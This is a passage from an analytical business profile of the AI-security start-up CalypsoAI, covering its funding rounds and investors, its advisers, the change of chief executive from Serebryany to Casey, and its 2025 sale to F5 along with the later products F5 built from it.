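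Sources with less of a stake in the matter agree with him about bans but not about guidelines. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bring Your Own AI* says that bans won't work and that leaders should set guidelines that let employees experiment. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, says a blanket ban is unlikely to work by itself because it may drive staff to use AI in secret. It also accepts that for some organisations the risks will outweigh the benefits.

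In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, used ChatGPT for work although the agency blocked it. The agency said that Gottumukkala had a temporary exception. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief's ChatGPT Use Reveals 'Shadow AI' Risks* (2026) presents this as an example of "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without an employer's approval, but if the agency approved the use, the case is better evidence that bans need exceptions than that people ignore them.

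## Who financed CalypsoAI, and how did Serebryany's time as chief executive end?

CalypsoAI raised a little over $40 million from investors before F5 bought it. Paladin Capital Group, a Washington investment company that backs security start-ups, led both large funding rounds and put in more than $27 million of that. Serebryany was chief executive during both rounds but had given up the job by the time of the sale.

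### The 2020 round

CalypsoAI raised $13 million in its first large round, which closed in July 2020. Paladin's co-investors included Lockheed Martin Ventures, which invests in start-ups for the weapons maker, and the venture firms 8VC, Lightspeed Venture Partners, Frontline Ventures, Manta Ray Ventures and Pallas Ventures. Mourad Yesayan, a managing director at Paladin, joined CalypsoAI's board.

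The company planned to spend part of the money expanding in Europe, which it chose because Europe led the world in regulating technology. Strict rules would have suited a company that sold independent tests.

In the announcement on Paladin Capital Group's website, Yesayan explained the investment partly by the founders' experience "across DoD, DARPA, and world class cyber security companies". That explanation relied on CalypsoAI's generous description of its founders.

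Axios was less impressed by the team. Judging from a staff photograph, it wrote that the company "appears to be overwhelmingly male and white", and added that experts consider a diverse team important for spotting bias in AI. This was awkward for a company offering to help customers keep their AI free of bias. CalypsoAI replied that it was working on diversity "like the rest of the tech community" and hiring a woman for a senior post, and that two of the general partners investing in the round were women.

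A photograph of a 17-person company is weak evidence. But Axios had asked how many employees were women or non-white, and the reply it published contained no numbers. The investors' partners were largely irrelevant to the question because they didn't work at CalypsoAI.

### The 2023 round

In June 2023, two months after launching Moderator, CalypsoAI raised another $23 million. Paladin again led the round, and Lockheed Martin Ventures returned. The new investors were Expeditions Fund and Hakluyt Capital, the investment arm of a London advisory firm founded by former British intelligence officers. The technology entrepreneur Auren Hoffman also invested, as did Anne Wojcicki, who ran the genetic-testing company 23andMe, and Susan Wojcicki, who had run YouTube until that February.

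CalypsoAI called this a "Series A-1", a name start-ups usually give to an extension of their first large round. The lead investor already owned a large stake, so its investment was less independent evidence of the company's worth than a new lead investor's would have been. Neither announcement gave a valuation.

In its article on why it invested, Paladin Capital Group compared AI security to web application security, which every company had eventually needed. Since 2020, it had expected businesses and government agencies to adopt AI widely and then need tools to manage the risks. It also treated company bans on ChatGPT as evidence of demand. The bans showed that employers were worried, but it was not obvious that they would pay for a filter, which costs much more than a ban.

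Paladin's claim to have foreseen this is mostly accurate. The 2020 announcement already described AI moving into important systems that nobody could properly check or secure. But it didn't mention chatbots, and the product Paladin first backed was for testing models. Paladin was right about the general need, which CalypsoAI later met with a different product.

### The other $2.2 million

After the 2023 round, CalypsoAI put its total funding at $38.2 million. The two rounds account for $36 million, which leaves $2.2 million from elsewhere. Most of that probably came in before July 2020, by which time the company had been paying for staff and prototypes for nearly two years. The $2.2 million probably doesn't include the government research contracts, because start-ups don't normally count sales as funding.

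Empros Capital may have supplied some of the money. CalypsoAI regularly named Empros among its backers, but the published investor lists for the two rounds don't include it. Empros could also have been one of the unnamed "other" investors in 2020.

### What Lockheed Martin could gain

The equipment Lockheed Martin sells to the Pentagon increasingly depends on AI, and Lockheed has to persuade the Pentagon that it works. A small stake in a company that tests AI gives Lockheed an early look at the tests, some contact with the engineers, and a share of the profit if somebody buys the company. In return, the start-up can name a famous defence contractor as a backer.

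Lockheed's shareholding created an obvious conflict of interest, because CalypsoAI sold itself as an independent tester and might have to test Lockheed's models. There is no sign that Lockheed influenced a test, and its holding was probably small, but an agency relying on CalypsoAI's test of a Lockheed model would still have wanted to know about the shareholding.

One of 8VC's founders, Joe Lonsdale, also co-founded Palantir, which became CalypsoAI's partner in 2023 and its customer in 2024. That connection may have helped with introductions to Palantir, but Gibian had worked there too and could also have made them.

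Paladin provided roughly two-thirds of the money. The other dozen or so known investors together provided the remaining third, a smaller share than their prominence suggests.

### Advisers for two kinds of customer

CalypsoAI chose its advisers to suit the customers it wanted at the time. In June 2022, three months after the JAIC agreement, it appointed David Spirk as a special adviser (CalypsoAI, 2022). Spirk had just been the Defense Department's chief data officer, and his review of its data projects had led the department to create a single office for data and AI. He was well placed to advise the company on how the Pentagon would buy and use models.

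The two advisers who joined in May 2023, weeks after Moderator's launch, were better known in business. CalypsoAI (2023) first announced Gary McGraw, a software security specialist with doctorates in cognitive science and computer science. McGraw had co-founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, and said machine-learning security reminded him of software security 23 years earlier. His knowledge was relevant to both company products.

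Jim Routh could help more directly with sales. He had run security at CVS Health, Aetna, American Express and MassMutual, among others, so he had held much the same job as the people Moderator's salespeople had to convince. He said he was joining to bring the company's commercial products "into the enterprise space", according to CalypsoAI (2023).

### The handover to Donnchadh Casey

In February 2024, CalypsoAI hired Donnchadh Casey as chief operating officer. Casey was based in Dublin and had spent nine years at Qualtrics, which makes software for customer and employee surveys. As its chief customer officer, he was responsible for keeping 20,000 customers and selling more to them. His job at CalypsoAI was to oversee sales strategy and look after customers, working closely with Serebryany.

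Six months later, on 6 August 2024, CalypsoAI announced that Casey was taking over as chief executive and that Serebryany would stay on the board. In the announcement, Serebryany said the company had succeeded in building an industry, "which leads to a natural transition point". Silicon Republic reported the change the next day and gave no other reason.

That is the only explanation on record, and it isn't very informative. When Casey joined in February, he called AI security an "emerging" market, so there would seem to have been plenty left for a founder to do.

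The most likely explanation is that the company now needed someone who knew how to sell software to large businesses. Casey had that background, while Serebryany's was in government and product development. The company was also expanding in Ireland, where Casey was already based. In the summer of 2023, a spokesperson told Silicon Republic that the Irish staff would grow from 20 to 50.

The board may have hired Casey as a successor from the start, although the February announcement didn't mention a succession. It may also have wanted a change that Serebryany didn't want. Paladin had a board seat and had provided most of the money, so it was well placed to push for one, but there is no evidence that it did. CalypsoAI described its growth as "explosive" but didn't publish its revenue, so outsiders can't tell whether Casey took over a business that was selling well or one that needed fixing.

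Serebryany's seat on the board is only weak evidence that the parting was friendly, because founders often have a right to a seat and companies have good reason to make any change of chief executive look amicable.

### The sale to F5

Under Casey, CalypsoAI sold both filtering and testing. Its software used AI agents to attack customers' AI systems and find their weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. This was much like the testing business of Serebryany's early years, though the targets were now mostly language models instead of image classifiers.

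In April 2025 the company raised money from Crosspoint Capital, an investment firm that also part-owned the RSA Conference, a large annual security industry event. CalypsoAI reached the final two in the conference's start-up contest that spring. Paladin described this as recognition of CalypsoAI as "the most advanced" platform of its kind, although the company finished second.

The size of Crosspoint's investment is unclear, but the funding totals give a range. CalypsoAI had raised $38.2 million by August 2024 and more than $40 million by the sale. SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025) puts the $180 million sale price at more than four times the funding, so the total raised must have been below $45 million. Crosspoint and any other investors therefore put in between about $2 million and $7 million after the handover.

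F5 announced the purchase on 11 September 2025. Washington Technology's *F5 to acquire CalypsoAI for $180M in AI security move* (2025) and SiliconANGLE both described it as a cash deal, but F5 said the $180 million price was "financed primarily with cash". F5 gave the same terms in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

In its later *Form 10-Q* (2026), F5 reported that the deal closed on 26 September 2025 and recorded a lower price in its accounts, $145.2 million in cash. It did not explain the difference of nearly $35 million from the earlier figure of $180 million. The higher figure may have included payments to employees who agreed to stay, which accounting rules treat as wages rather than part of the purchase price, so both figures may well be right.

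F5 assigned $16.9 million of that sum to CalypsoAI's technology and $14.2 million to its other assets, after debts. The remaining $114 million was goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to any separate asset. F5 attributed it mainly to the benefits of combining the two businesses. These values were preliminary, but they suggest that F5 was paying mostly for a quick start in a new market. CalypsoAI's revenue was too small to be material to F5, which takes in about $800 million a quarter.

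### What F5 has done with the product

Three days after the deal closed, F5 (2025) relaunched the software as two products under its own name. F5 AI Guardrails does what Moderator did. F5 AI Red Team runs simulated attacks, and customers can turn the results into new rules for Guardrails. F5 (2026) put both on general sale in January and said that large companies in finance and healthcare were already using them.

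In June, F5 (2026) made them part of a larger AI Security Platform and bought another start-up, SurePath AI, whose software monitors a company's network for AI tools that employees use without approval. This partly addresses Moderator's inability to track employees who bypassed it, though the software would presumably still miss anyone using a private phone connection.

F5 said the platform had shown "up to 98.2% security efficacy" in independent testing. That is more evidence than CalypsoAI offered at Moderator's launch, but "up to" means this was the best result, and F5 didn't name the tester or give the false alarm rate in its announcement. Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, said, "Most AI security today is a wrapper around a chatbot," which would have been a reasonable description of Moderator in 2023.

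### Who made money from the sale

The announced price was about 4.5 times the money raised, or 3.6 times using the figure in F5's accounts. These multiples overstate the investors' return, because they had to share the price with the founders and employees. Paladin would have needed about $120 million, or two-thirds of the announced price, to get back 4.5 times its $27 million, and it probably received a good deal less. Michael Steed, Paladin's founder, promised his own investors "excellent returns" without giving a number.

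Serebryany's proceeds are even harder to work out, because his shareholding isn't public. If every share had received an equal part of the $145.2 million, a 10% stake would have brought him $14.5 million before tax, and a 20% stake $29 million.

Even a known percentage might not be enough to work out a founder's payout. Each funding round normally shrinks a founder's percentage, and a founder who leaves early may have to give up some shares. Venture investors also usually hold preferred shares, which can entitle them to their money back before anyone else is paid. This matters less when a company sells for several times what it raised, because most investors then do better by taking their percentage of the price instead. But some contracts let investors get their money back and also take a share of what remains.

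### Serebryany since the sale

Serebryany's role on the board is last documented in August 2024. F5 bought CalypsoAI and made it a wholly owned subsidiary, which normally ends the old board's term. In its announcement of the sale, Paladin named Yesayan as a board member and didn't mention Serebryany.

He doesn't seem to have gone to F5 either. CalypsoAI's *About Us* page, which carries a notice that the company is now part of F5, lists Casey as chief executive, James White as president and chief technical officer, and Yash Tulsani as business and finance chief.

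The only lead on what Serebryany did next is Welcome to the Jungle, which lists him as a venture partner at Flex Capital. The connection is plausible because Auren Hoffman, a general partner there, invested in CalypsoAI in 2023. But Serebryany may have taken the role while he was still running CalypsoAI. No new company or full-time job has been confirmed.
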